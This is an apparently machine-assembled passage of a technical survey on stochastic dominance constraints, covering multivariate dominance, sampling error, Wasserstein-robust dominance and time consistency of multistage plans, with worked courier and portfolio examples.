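The scaled margin model always returns a portfolio, even when none dominates the benchmark. For the benchmark that pays 0.6 or 2, the best share is about 0.47, and the portfolio pays about 0.07 less than the benchmark in both cases. The investor therefore has to check that the margin is not negative before relying on the result.

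A benchmark can also be too weak to limit risk. In the running example, if the benchmark pays 0 or 2, putting everything in the risky asset dominates it, so the constraint has no effect. A high average return does not prevent this. Of Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's four benchmarks, the index of 26 assets had the highest average return but implied the least risk aversion.

A market index may be too risky a benchmark for a cautious investor. The S&P 500 fell by about a third from its peak during Valle and Beasley's test, and a portfolio that dominates its daily returns could fall further, because the constraint does not depend on the order of those returns. A mix of the index and Treasury bills would be a stricter benchmark on losses, and an investor who can hold both can still satisfy the constraint.

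## Decisions with several kinds of outcome

A portfolio has one outcome, money, but many decisions have several outcomes that people hesitate to combine at a fixed rate. Küçükyavuz and Noyan mention relief networks and homeland security budgets, and a learning agent may have one score for usefulness and another for harm. The simplest approach gives each outcome its own benchmark and dominance constraint, but this does not prevent bad outcomes from occurring together.

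Suppose a courier scores each parcel +1 if it is on time and −1 if it is late, and separately +1 if it is intact and −1 if it is damaged. Under the benchmark Y, each score is +1 half the time, independently of the other. Under the alternative X, half the parcels arrive on time and intact, and the rest arrive late and damaged. Each score has the same distribution under X as under Y, so X satisfies a separate dominance constraint on each score. But the total score is always 2 or −2 under X, while under Y it is 0 half the time. The total falls short of 0 by an average of 1 under X and 0.5 under Y, so X's total does not have second-order dominance over Y's.

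### Three ways to compare several outcomes at once

Linear dominance compares weighted sums of the outcomes. X dominates Y with respect to a set C of nonnegative weight vectors if, for every c in C, c·X = c₁X₁ + … + c_dX_d dominates c·Y in the second order. Noyan and Rudolf (2012) point out in *Optimization with multivariate conditional value-at-risk constraints* that constraining each outcome separately is the special case in which each vector in C puts all its weight on one outcome.

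Utility dominance requires E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every nondecreasing concave function u of the whole vector. Its first-order version drops the word "concave".

Lower-orthant dominance compares the probabilities that all outcomes are low together:

P(X₁ ≤ v₁, …, X_d ≤ v_d) ≤ P(Y₁ ≤ v₁, …, Y_d ≤ v_d) for every v.

A third courier, Z, helps to separate these relations. Every parcel that Z delivers has exactly one fault, lateness or damage, with equal probability.

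| Courier | Total score | Chance that both scores are low | Chance that both are high | Average of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2 or 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y | −2, 0 or 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Utility dominance implies linear dominance for any nonnegative weights. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2008) explain in *A Cutting Surface Method for Uncertain Linear Programs* that a concave nondecreasing function of a weighted sum is also a concave nondecreasing function of the vector. The converse is false, as Z and X show. The weighted sum is c₁ − c₂ or its negative under Z, and c₁ + c₂ or its negative under X, which is at least as spread out. So Z linearly dominates X for all nonnegative weights. But a customer who cares only about the lower of the two scores prefers X. The lower score is a concave nondecreasing function of the pair, so Z does not dominate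 X in utility.

First-order utility dominance implies lower-orthant dominance, but the concave version does not. For every concave utility, a guaranteed 0 on both scores is at least as good as Y. But it puts both scores at or below 0 with probability 1, compared with 1/4 for Y, and lower-orthant dominance requires this probability to be no higher than Y's.

With two outcomes, lower-orthant dominance implies linear dominance, because the expected shortfall of c·X below η is proportional to the integral of the joint distribution function along the line c·v = η. This implication can fail with three outcomes. Let X now take the values (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) with equal probability, and let Y be −X. Any two outcomes are independent under both X and Y, and all three are low with probability 0 for X and 1/4 for Y, so X has lower-orthant dominance over Y. But X's total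 is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise, while Y's is −3 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. X does not have linear dominance over Y, because its total has an expected shortfall below 1 of 1.5, compared with 1 for Y.

If the components of X are independent of each other, and so are those of Y, separate second-order constraints imply utility dominance. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra reproduce a proof of this by Huang and co-authors (1978).

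### Computing with a continuum of weights

A linear dominance constraint must hold for every weight vector in C and at every threshold. *Optimization with multivariate stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2009) develops the theory for all nonnegative weights. The multiplier is again a utility function, now of the whole vector of outcomes. It is an average of functions u_c(c·w), each nondecreasing and concave in one weighted sum. The multiplier therefore implies rates of exchange between outcomes as well as an attitude to risk.

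For the couriers, putting all the weight on c = (1, 1) and the threshold 0 gives the multiplier −(−w₁ − w₂)₊, which penalizes negative totals. Because Z linearly dominates X, every multiplier of this kind ranks Z at least as high as X, so none can represent the customer who cares about the lower score.

The 2009 paper proposed no algorithm, as Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2010), in *Sample average approximation of stochastic dominance constrained programs*, note. A later article, also called *Optimization with multivariate stochastic dominance constraints*, added a primal and a dual numerical method. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra found a finite method for linear problems with finitely many scenarios, in which C is a polyhedron, a set with flat faces:

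1. Only the ratios between weights matter, so C can be cut down to a bounded set.
2. For a given c, it is enough to check the thresholds c·yᵢ, where the yᵢ are the benchmark's outcomes.
3. At each threshold, the slack is the benchmark's expected shortfall minus the decision's. As functions of c, both shortfalls are convex.
4. Replacing each term of the benchmark's shortfall with an auxiliary variable that is at least as large makes the slack concave in c and these variables together. A concave function on a polyhedron that has a minimum takes it at a corner.

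The corners depend on C and the benchmark but not on the decision, so the same finite list of weight vectors works for every decision, and the problem becomes a linear program.

In one of their examples, a plan runs two activities at levels x₁ and x₂. The benchmark uses either 190 units of one resource and 45 of another, or 210 and 35, with equal probability. The plan uses either 5x₁ + 2x₂ or 3x₁ + 2x₂ of the first resource, and x₁ of the second. With x₁ = 40 and x₂ = 5, it uses 210 or 130 of the first and 40 of the second, which passes the separate test for each resource. But one of the corners gives the second resource twice the weight of the first. The benchmark's weighted total is then always 280, because the differences in its use of the two resources cancel out, while the plan's can reach 290. The plan therefore fails at this corner, which adds the constraint 7x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 280.

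The number of corners can grow exponentially, so Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra add them only as needed, with the same kind of cutting-plane method as before. The difficult step is the separation problem, finding a weight vector at which a given decision violates the constraint. The violation is a difference of two convex functions of the weights, so it can have peaks almost anywhere. With weights t and 1 − t, courier X's largest violation against Y is min(t, 1 − t)/2, which peaks at equal weights and is zero at the ends. If Z is compared with a sure score of 0 on both counts, the violation is |2t − 1|/2, which is zero at equal weights and peaks at both ends.

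Many scenarios can produce many peaks, so a local search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra therefore use branch and cut, with a binary variable for each scenario that indicates whether that scenario misses the threshold.

Utility dominance is stricter but easier to compute with. Armbruster and Luedtke showed in *Models and Formulations for Multivariate Dominance Constrained Stochastic Programs* (2010) that the second-order version needs only linear constraints and the first-order version needs mixed-integer ones. They tested these formulations on budget allocation and on radiation treatment for organs that move.

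The matching of scenarios to benchmark outcomes described earlier extends to vectors. The average of the benchmark vectors matched to a scenario must be at or below the scenario's outcome in every component, and each benchmark vector must receive its own probability in total. If X is the benchmark, Z's outcome (1, −1) can be matched only with (−1, −1), because any weight on (1, 1) would raise the average of the second score above −1. The same holds for (−1, 1), so (−1, −1) would need a probability of 1. It has only 1/2, so Z fails the constraint.

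### Which trade-offs the weights permit

The set C determines how much of one outcome people may give up for another. Suppose there are two riskless outcomes whose weights sum to 1, and the first weight can be anything from a to 1 − a. A decision that loses one unit of either outcome must then gain at least (1 − a)/a units of the other.

| Range of each weight | Gain needed to offset a loss of 1 |
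|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 19 |
| 0 to 1 | no gain is enough |

The same limits apply to the average outcomes of risky decisions, because second-order dominance requires every weighted sum to have a mean at least as high as the benchmark's. If C contains all nonnegative weights and cost is one of the outcomes, a plan that saves a thousand lives on average but costs one dollar more than the benchmark fails. A smaller set C permits more decisions, but someone has to justify leaving out the other weights.

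Hu and colleagues suggest asking several decision makers for weights and taking the convex hull of their answers, which includes every average of them. This can be stricter than satisfying everyone who was asked. If one decision maker cares only about punctuality and another only about damage, courier X satisfies both, but it fails under equal weights, which are also in the convex hull.

For large surveys, they propose an ellipsoid that is a statistical confidence region for the average weight, which limits the influence of outliers. But the region shrinks as the number of respondents grows, even if they disagree just as much. Suppose half of 10,000 respondents give punctuality a weight of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. A 95 percent region contains only weights within about 0.01 of 0.5, so the constraint doesn't protect either group's view.

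The components can also be rewards at different times, with C as a family of discount sequences. Dentcheva and Ruszczynski compare reward sequences this way in *Stochastic dynamic optimization with multivariate stochastic dominance constraints*. A large family of discount sequences makes it hard to justify present losses by future gains.

### CVaR constraints for every weighted sum

Noyan and Rudolf consider multivariate dominance too demanding for many practical problems, some of which have no feasible decision under it. In a homeland security budget problem, Hu and co-authors had to use the shortfall tolerance mentioned earlier for this reason. Noyan and Rudolf show that a tolerance of ι allows CVaR at level p to fall below the benchmark's by up to ι/p, so the tolerance is loosest for rare disasters. With ι = 0.01, the mean can be at most 0.01 lower, but the average of the worst 1 percent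 of outcomes can be 1 unit lower.

They propose choosing one or more levels p and requiring

CVaR_p(c·X) ≥ CVaR_p(c·Y) for every c in C.

If C is a polyhedron and there are finitely many scenarios, finitely many weight vectors are again enough. Their algorithm alternates between solving for the decision, which is a linear program when the original problem is linear, and solving a mixed-integer program that looks for a weight vector whose constraint the decision violates.

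As with a single outcome, checking only the chosen levels can miss a violation. For the total score, the worst half of cases averages −2 under courier X and −1 under courier Y, so X fails at p = 0.5. But X passes at every level up to 0.25 and from 0.75 upward, for any nonnegative weights.

### Learning when the trade-off is unknown

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector of rewards, and its designers may not know how the eventual user will value them. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, consider users who will run a policy only once, such as a town choosing between a gas plant and battery storage. These users should maximize the expected utility of the return, E[u(X)], rather than the utility of the average return, u(E[X]).

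The utility of the average and the expected utility can rank lotteries differently when u is nonlinear. In one of their examples, u(x) = x₁² + x₂². The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The utility of the average is higher for the first lottery (18 versus 12.02), but the expected utility is higher for the second (19.4 versus 19).

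When u is unknown, Hayes and colleagues propose keeping every policy that no other policy dominates, which they call the ESR set. One policy dominates another under *expected scalarised returns (ESR) dominance* if its joint distribution function is never higher than the other's and is lower somewhere. This is a strict form of lower-orthant dominance. They tested a learning algorithm on two bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown reward distributions, and the algorithm learned the ESR set in both. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) describes the ESR set as the first solution set for sequential problems under the ESR criterion.

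Hayes and colleagues' theorem for two rewards assumes that ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0, meaning that an extra unit of one reward is worth no more when the other is high than when it is low. Their claim that the dominance relation covers every increasing utility function is therefore too broad. For users whose utility functions violate the assumption, the relation can discard a policy they would want. For example, courier Y dominates X under this relation, so X drops out of the set. But a customer who needs the parcel both on time and intact gets it that way half of the time from X and a quarter of the time from Y.

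They also give another definition, which they treat as equivalent. It compares the probabilities that the return is at least as good as v in every component and better in at least one. This probability is higher for X at v = (0, 0), 1/2 against 1/4, and higher for Y at v = (−1, −1), 3/4 against 1/2. Neither courier dominates under this definition, so both stay in the set.

*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) uses lower-orthant dominance to improve a single policy. Its algorithm, ORDO, compares a candidate policy with the current one, called the incumbent. At order 1 it compares their joint distribution functions, and each higher order integrates these functions once more over every component. The worst-case dominance gap is the largest amount by which the candidate's function exceeds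 the incumbent's at any v. If Y is the incumbent, X has a gap of 1/4 at order 1, which occurs at points where both scores are low. If X is the incumbent, Y has no positive gap and counts as an improvement.

At order 2 the functions contain products of shortfalls, such as (v₁ − X₁)₊(v₂ − X₂)₊, which have kinks where a shortfall reaches zero. Kaya and colleagues smooth these kinks to make the gradients more stable. Under some regularity assumptions, they prove that ORDO reaches an ε-almost non-dominated policy, meaning that no policy in the class considered improves on it by more than ε.

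This guarantee compares the policy with its available alternatives, so it does not ensure that the policy dominates a fixed benchmark. At order 1, ε is a difference in probability. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee can hold even if the policy has a 0.005 probability of a disaster that another policy would avoid, however severe the disaster is. Because the order is lower-orthant, replacing courier X with Z counts as an improvement, although every parcel would then arrive either late or damaged.

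## Constraints estimated from samples or uncertain models

The constraints so far compare distributions that are known exactly. In practice, these distributions must be estimated from data or a simulation, so a decision that dominates the benchmark under the estimated distributions may not dominate it under the true ones. Researchers either allow for sampling error or require dominance under every distribution that is plausible given the data.

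### Solving with sampled distributions

Sample average approximation draws N scenarios from the true distribution, gives each a probability of 1/N, and solves the resulting problem as if it were the real one. For second-order dominance, averages over the draws replace the two expected shortfalls:

(1/N) Σ (η − X_j)₊ ≤ (1/N) Σ (η − Y_j)₊ for every η.

Small errors in these averages do not matter for a decision that has slack at every threshold. But an optimizer usually returns a decision at the limit of what the constraint permits. If one threshold is binding, the estimated limit is looser than the true limit about half of the time.

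Suppose an investor knows that the benchmark pays 0 with probability 0.3 and 1.3 otherwise. The investor again puts a share x in the risky asset, which pays 0 or 3 with equal probability, but estimates the probability of the bad case from 100 draws. At the threshold 1.3, the benchmark's expected shortfall is 0.39 and the portfolio's is (0.3 + x)/2 for shares of at least 0.15, so the largest share that satisfies the true constraint is 0.48. If only 45 of the draws are bad, the estimated shortfall is 0.45(0.3 + x), and the sampled problem permits a share of 0.57. The sampled problem permits too large a share whenever fewer than 50 draws are bad, which happens 46 percent of the time.

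A safety margin makes such errors rarer. If the investor requires the estimated shortfall at 1.3 to be at least 0.065 below the benchmark's, the chosen share is too large only when 41 or fewer draws are bad, which has a probability of 4.4 percent. But with exactly 50 bad draws, the investor can now choose a share of only 0.35, and the mean falls from 1.24 to 1.175.

In some problems, no decision satisfies the dominance constraint with a margin. In an example by Hu and colleagues, the benchmark pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a decision z pays −z² for certain, so only z = 0 dominates the benchmark. With an odd number of draws, the benchmark's sample mean is never exactly zero. If it is positive, no decision satisfies the sampled constraint, and if it is negative, nonzero values of z near zero also satisfy it, although they don't truly dominate the benchmark. For example, with 51 draws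 of −1 and 50 of 1, any z from 0 to 0.0995 satisfies the sampled constraint. If the objective rewards a larger z, the sampled problem with an odd number of draws therefore never produces a decision that truly dominates the benchmark.

### How many draws are enough

Hu and colleagues prove that the sampled problem's permitted set, optimal value and solutions converge to the true ones as N grows. They assume that the set of available decisions is closed and bounded, that the objective is continuous, and that payoffs change at most in proportion to changes in the decision. They also assume that tightening the constraint slightly removes only a small part of the permitted set. The example with −z² fails this last condition because any tightening removes the only permitted decision. Convex problems satisfy it if some decision has slack at every threshold considered. Hu and colleagues use the small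 shortfall tolerance described earlier to provide slack at the benchmark's lowest outcome too.

A second theorem gives a sample size. It requires light tails, meaning roughly that the probability of extreme outcomes falls at least exponentially with their size. Let S_N be the set of decisions that pass in the sample. Let S⁻ᵋ be the decisions that truly pass with a margin of ε at every threshold, and Sᵋ those that truly violate the constraint by at most ε. Then

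P(S⁻ᵋ ⊆ S_N ⊆ Sᵋ) ≥ 1 − C exp(−Nτ²/(12σ²)),

where τ is a sufficiently small number below 2ε, σ² is the largest of several variances, including those of the shortfalls, and C depends on the size and dimension of the problem. A probability of at least 1 − β therefore requires no more than

N = (12σ²/τ²) ln(C/β)

draws, rounded up. Halving τ roughly quadruples this number. Cutting β from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 3.9 to the logarithm, and the number of decision variables also enters only through the logarithm of C. Hu and colleagues describe the probability bound as very difficult to compute, so the formula is more useful for seeing how N scales than for choosing it.

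For practical use, they propose testing a candidate decision on fresh draws:

1. Draw M new groups of N scenarios.
2. In each group, find the candidate's largest violation over all thresholds.
3. Average these M numbers and add 1.645 standard errors, for 95 percent confidence.
4. Accept the candidate if the result is zero or less.

The largest violation in a sample overestimates the true largest violation on average, so the test is biased toward rejection. If a candidate decision passes, the procedure searches for a smaller margin at which it also passes. Each test can err, so trying many margins makes it more likely that a bad decision passes.

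Fresh draws can also be used to estimate how much a better decision could improve the objective. As explained earlier, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper limit on the best objective value for any choice of multipliers. Hu and colleagues take the multipliers from one sample and estimate this limit on other samples. If the candidate decision's objective value is close to the limit, more draws would bring little improvement.

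Light tails are a strong assumption for a method meant to control risk. *Sample average approximation with heavier tails I* (Oliveira and Thompson, 2017) assumes only finite second moments. Its results cover finitely many expected-value constraints, and second-order dominance reduces to these when the benchmark has finitely many known outcomes. With N samples, the error shrinks like 1/√N and depends on the number of constraints only through its logarithm. For convex problems with strict slack, the sampled solution satisfies the true constraints exactly with high probability. Without strict slack, as at the benchmark's lowest outcome, the solution is guaranteed only to nearly satisfy them.

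### Errors in the model

Stability theorems cover errors of any origin, including a wrong model. They bound the change in the solution in terms of the distance between the assumed and true distributions. For second-order constraints, Dentcheva and Römisch use the sum of two distances. The first is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the random factors, such as asset returns. It is the smallest average amount by which outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. The second is the largest gap between the benchmark's true and assumed shortfall curves. This sum is the measure of error in the earlier result that small errors change the optimal value at most in proportion to their size. The result also holds for the permitted set. It assumes a bounded set of decisions, payoffs that change at most in proportion to changes in the random factors, and uniform dominance.

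If the solution is also unique and all outcomes are bounded, the sampled optimal value has an error of order 1/√N with a known kind of limiting distribution. Resampling the data can then give confidence intervals for the optimal value.

First-order constraints compare probabilities, so Dentcheva and colleagues measure errors in probabilities. Their distance includes the largest error in the probability that any available decision reaches any threshold in an interval [a, b], and the largest error in the benchmark's distribution function. They require a continuous benchmark distribution and, at each solution, a direction in which the decision can move to gain slack at every binding threshold. Under these conditions, the optimal value again changes at most in proportion to the error. The earlier two-asset example does not meet them, because its benchmark is discrete and every small move away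 from either asset violates the constraint.

### Rare events that a sample misses

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a sample size that does not depend on the distribution. If F_N is the distribution function of N independent draws from F, then

P(max over η of |F_N(η) − F(η)| > δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nδ²).

For an error of at most 0.01 at every threshold with 95 percent confidence, N must be ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400.

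An error of 0.01 is ten million times larger than a probability of one in a billion. A sample of 18,400 draws has only about a 1 in 54,000 chance of containing an event that rare. If an event never occurs in the sample, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 1 in 6,100. A 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event requires three billion draws. So no finite sample can establish first-order dominance at very low thresholds without further assumptions.

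The problem is worse for second-order dominance, because shortfalls also depend on the size of a loss. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a billion adds about 1 to the expected shortfall at ordinary thresholds, while the sampled shortfall almost certainly omits it. The formula by Hu and colleagues accounts for this loss through the variance, which is about a billion, and gives a required N of more than 10¹⁴ for τ = 0.01. But someone who estimates the variance from the same sample would not discover that N must be so large, and an agent that learns only from sampled runs has the same problem.

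### Dominance under every plausible distribution

Dentcheva and Ruszczynski (2010), in *Robust stochastic dominance and its application to risk-averse optimization*, introduced a stricter relation for uncertain models. Let 𝒬 be an ambiguity set, meaning a set of distributions that might be the true one. X robustly dominates Y in the second order if

E_P[(η − X)₊] ≤ E_P[(η − Y)₊] for every η and every P in 𝒬.

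In the running example, the benchmark pays 0.6 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the permitted shares of the risky asset run from 0.1 to 0.4. If the probability of the risky asset's bad case can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 while the benchmark's distribution stays fixed, the constraint is hardest to satisfy at 0.55. At the threshold 1.5, the constraint then becomes 0.55(0.5 + x) ≤ 0.45, which limits the share x to 0.318 and the mean, at equal probabilities, to 1.159.

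The result is different if the benchmark depends on the same event and pays 0.6 exactly when the risky asset pays 0. A share of 0.4 then pays at least as much as the benchmark in both cases, so it dominates whatever the event's probability. Robustness adds no further restriction here because the benchmark's distribution changes along with the portfolio's.

The dual adds distributions to the earlier construction. Each multiplier μᵢ now belongs to a pair, a threshold ηᵢ and a distribution Pᵢ:

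L = f(x) + Σ μᵢ (E_{Pᵢ}[(ηᵢ − Y)₊] − E_{Pᵢ}[(ηᵢ − X)₊]).

Collecting the terms for each distribution gives one concave utility function u_j per distribution P_j, so

L = f(x) + Σ_j (E_{P_j}[u_j(X)] − E_{P_j}[u_j(Y)]).

The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that minimize the maximum of L over all decisions. At the optimum, only pairs with a binding constraint have positive weight. The solution therefore implies a pessimistic view of the probabilities as well as an attitude to risk.

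With the fixed benchmark, a multiplier of 10/11 on the constraint at threshold 1.5 and bad-case probability 0.55 supports the share of 0.318. The multiplier adds 10/11 × 0.55 = 0.5 to the bad case's ordinary weight of 0.5, so a unit in the bad case counts twice as much as a unit in the good case.

A worst-case expectation over a set of distributions is a coherent risk measure, so robust dominance combines risk measures with utility functions. Dentcheva and Ruszczynski derive necessary and sufficient optimality conditions for convex problems of this form. For nonconvex problems with some smoothness, their conditions are only necessary.

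### Moment sets and Wasserstein balls

*Distributionally robust second-order stochastic dominance constrained optimization with Wasserstein distance* (Mei, Liu and Chen, 2021) divides ambiguity sets into two main types. A moment-based set contains every distribution that satisfies given conditions on moments such as the mean and variance. A distance-based set contains every distribution close enough to a central one, usually that of the sample. If the distance is Wasserstein, the set is called a Wasserstein ball, and its radius ε is the largest average distance that probability mass may move from the central distribution.

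Moment sets are easy to specify, but they can remain large however much data there is, because many distributions share the same mean and variance. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 adds only about 1 to the variance, so a set that allows a variance of 2 may include a distribution with this risk even when the true distribution has none.

A Wasserstein ball can shrink toward the true distribution as data accumulate. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) centers the ball on the sample and chooses its radius so that it contains the true distribution with high confidence. The worst-case cost within the ball is then an upper confidence bound on the cost in new data. With a radius of zero, the method reduces to sample average approximation.

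The radius needed for this confidence can shrink slowly. With m random factors, where m is at least 3, the distance between a sample of N observations and its source distribution typically falls like N^(−1/m), so with eight assets, halving the distance takes about 256 times as many observations. The guarantee also needs assumptions about the tails. A ball of radius 0.01 includes a one-in-a-billion chance of losing ten million, which no realistic sample would contain, but it excludes the same chance of losing a billion.

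### When robustness makes a fixed benchmark impossible to dominate

The worst-case expectation of a function Ψ over a Wasserstein ball has a useful dual form:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [λε + (1/N) Σ max over ξ of (Ψ(ξ) − λ|ξ − ξᵢ|)],

where ξ₁, …, ξ_N are the data and λ is a price per unit of movement. Take Ψ(ξ) = (η − ξ)₊ and suppose that outcomes have no lower limit. Moving an outcome down by one unit adds at most one unit of shortfall. At a price below 1, moving outcomes ever lower therefore gives an unlimited gain, while at a price of 1 no movement gives any gain. The minimum is at λ = 1, so the worst-case shortfall is the sampled shortfall plus ε.

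This holds at every threshold, even those far below all the data. For example, a ball of radius 0.001 includes distributions with a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome 1,000 lower, or a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome a million lower.

If a fixed benchmark has a lowest outcome, its shortfall at that threshold is zero, so no decision whose outcome can fall without limit robustly dominates it. In the running example, holding a share x in a risky asset with no lower limit on its payoff adds εx to the shortfall at every threshold. At the threshold 0.6, this rules out every share except zero, and a share of zero violates the constraint at 1.5. No portfolio therefore satisfies the constraint for any positive radius ε, and more data do not help unless the radius reaches zero.

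One remedy is a reliable lower limit on outcomes. If the risky asset can never pay less than 0, a portfolio with at most a 0.4 share in it can never pay less than 0.6. The worst change at 1.5 then moves some probability from a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 0. Because this is a distance of 3, a radius of ε can raise the probability of the bad case by ε/3.

| Radius | Highest probability of the bad case | Permitted shares | Best mean at equal probabilities |
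|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.143 to 0.318 | 1.159 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 only | 1.125 |
| 0.33 | 0.61 | none | – |

The limit has to come from knowledge of the asset, such as the fact that a shareholder cannot lose more than the price of a share. The lowest return in the data is not a safe substitute.

Another remedy is to compare shortfalls only at thresholds above the benchmark's lowest outcome. As shown earlier, a share of 0.25 has a slack of 0.075 at every threshold from 0.8 to 1.5. If the risky asset's payoff is unbounded, the worst case adds 0.25ε to the shortfall, so this share satisfies the constraint up to a radius of ε = 0.3. As before, this remedy weakens protection against large, rare losses. Allowing a tolerance of at least εx at every threshold also makes the problem feasible, but weakens protection similarly.

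Even with such restrictions, too large a radius can rule out every decision, as in the last row of the table. For ordinary expected-value constraints, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Expected Value Constraints* (2021) derives criteria for which combinations of radius and constraint level are feasible. It also uses the size of the ambiguity set to estimate the probability that a decision satisfies the constraint in new data.

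### Algorithms and their results

Mei and colleagues use a benchmark portfolio built from the same assets as the portfolio being chosen, so the benchmark's distribution changes with the model. This keeps the problem feasible, because the benchmark weakly dominates itself under every distribution and so satisfies the constraint. They also assume that the benchmark's range is bounded.

The method computes an optimistic and a conservative bound on the best mean return. The optimistic bound checks only finitely many scenarios and thresholds, and the dual form above turns the problem into a linear program. The conservative bound divides the thresholds into K intervals and makes the constraint stricter within each interval by letting each scenario use the threshold that is worst for the portfolio. The resulting problem is not convex, so the algorithm alternately improves the portfolio and the auxiliary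 variables.

With one interval, the stricter constraint requires the portfolio to pay at least as much as the benchmark in every scenario, which is why the benchmark itself was the solution for K = 1 in the experiment. More intervals relax the requirement and bring the two limits closer together.

The experiment used the eight-asset data described earlier. The benchmark's mean return is 10.65 percent, and ordinary second-order dominance allows a mean return of up to 11.01 percent. The table shows the corresponding limits under robust dominance.

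| Radius | Conservative limit | Optimistic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10.83% | 10.88% |
| 0.0001 | 10.74% | 10.78% |
| 0.01 | 10.65% | 10.78% |
| 0.5 | 10.65% | 10.69% |
| 1 | 10.65% | 10.65% |

A radius of 0.0001 removes between 63 and 76 percent of the gain over the benchmark. At this radius, the gap between the limits is about 0.4 percent of the return, which Mei and colleagues call quite satisfactory. However, this gap is about a third of the largest gain that the optimistic limit allows.

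Part of the loss probably comes from having any positive radius. Even a tiny radius gives some probability to every scenario in the model. Because the benchmark never falls below its own lowest possible outcome, the portfolio must not fall below that outcome in any scenario. This would explain why the optimistic limit falls quickly at first and then hardly changes between radii of 0.0001 and 0.01.

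The same threshold causes a problem in the theory. Both convergence theorems rely on conditions that imply strict slack at every threshold in the benchmark's range, but strict slack is impossible at the lowest threshold. The theorems would need a narrower range of thresholds or a small tolerance. The experiment also measures returns only on the historical data, so it shows the drawback of robustness but not its benefit.

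Peng and Delage (2020), in *Data-Driven Optimization with Distributionally Robust Second-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, use a Wasserstein ball and test decisions on new data. They prove finite-sample guarantees and convergence to the true problem for independent draws. They rewrite the constraint as a robust problem with several stages, in which auxiliary variables respond to the worst case. Limiting these responses to finitely many plans gives a conservative approximation, while checking only some scenarios gives an optimistic one. Under mild conditions, both are linear programs. They also give the first exact algorithm for the problem.

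In resource allocation experiments with synthetic and real data, the method with a well-tuned radius produced decisions that satisfied the constraint acceptably often on new data and strictly outperformed the reference strategy.

Peng and Delage also cover the case in which separate sources of information describe the decision and the benchmark. This version is stricter because the worst case can combine a bad distribution for the decision with a good one for the benchmark, so even the reference strategy can fail to dominate itself.

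## Keeping a dominance constraint consistent over time

An agent that acts in stages can solve its problem again whenever it receives new information, and under a dominance constraint the new solution may differ from the original plan. A plan is time consistent if it remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again later. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) describes such plans as ones that "do not have to be questioned later on".

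Plans that maximize expected reward are consistent over time. The overall mean is an average of the means in each branch, so a plan with the best overall mean also has the best mean in every branch that can occur. A dominance constraint instead limits a shortfall averaged over all branches, so what it permits in one branch depends on the shortfall in the others.

### A plan that fails its own test

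Suppose the benchmark pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The agent receives 2 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Payoffs and probabilities | Mean | Expected shortfall below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 1 on heads | 2 (0.5), 1 (0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
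| Gamble on heads | 2 (0.5), 10 (0.1), 0 (0.4) | 2 | 0.8 |
| Benchmark | 2 (0.5), 0 (0.5) | 1 | 1 |

Both plans dominate the benchmark, even in the first order, so the agent plans to gamble. Once the coin lands heads, the gamble yields 0 with probability 0.8, and its expected shortfall below 2 is 1.6, more than the benchmark's 1. An agent that imposes the second-order constraint again at this point must therefore abandon its plan and take the sure 1, whose shortfall is exactly 1. If it always does this, its overall outcome still dominates the benchmark, but the mean outcome is 1.5 instead of 2.

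Imposing a new constraint after the toss can also leave the agent with no feasible option. Under first-order dominance, neither option on heads is feasible, because the benchmark pays 2 half of the time and neither option pays 2 that often. Under second-order dominance, neither is feasible if the sure payment is 0.9, which is below the benchmark's mean. Before the toss, however, a plan to take the 0.9 on heads would have easily satisfied the constraint.

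### Holding to the first plan

The simplest repair is to commit to the original plan. In *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, Rudloff, Street and Valladão interpret a time-consistent policy as one whose planned decisions the decision maker will actually implement, and commitment forces the decision maker to implement them. Rigid commitment guarantees dominance of the overall outcome if the original probabilities were right, but it ignores new evidence. If the agent learns after heads that the gamble wins with probability 0.02, it still gives up a sure 1 for an expected 0.2.

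Several multistage models impose dominance only as seen from the start, so they need a commitment of this kind. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's *Stochastic dynamic optimization with discounted stochastic dominance constraints* (2008) compares reward sequences as described earlier, requiring the agent's discounted total to dominate the benchmark's under every discount sequence in a chosen family. The multipliers are again implied utility functions. The paper also proves that the solution maximizes an ordinary expected value under some random discount sequence. The weight on a reward therefore depends on the scenario as well as the date, much as θ gave the bad case double weight in the running example. The coin example is a special case of this model with a single payment, so reimposing the constraint later can change the plan here too.

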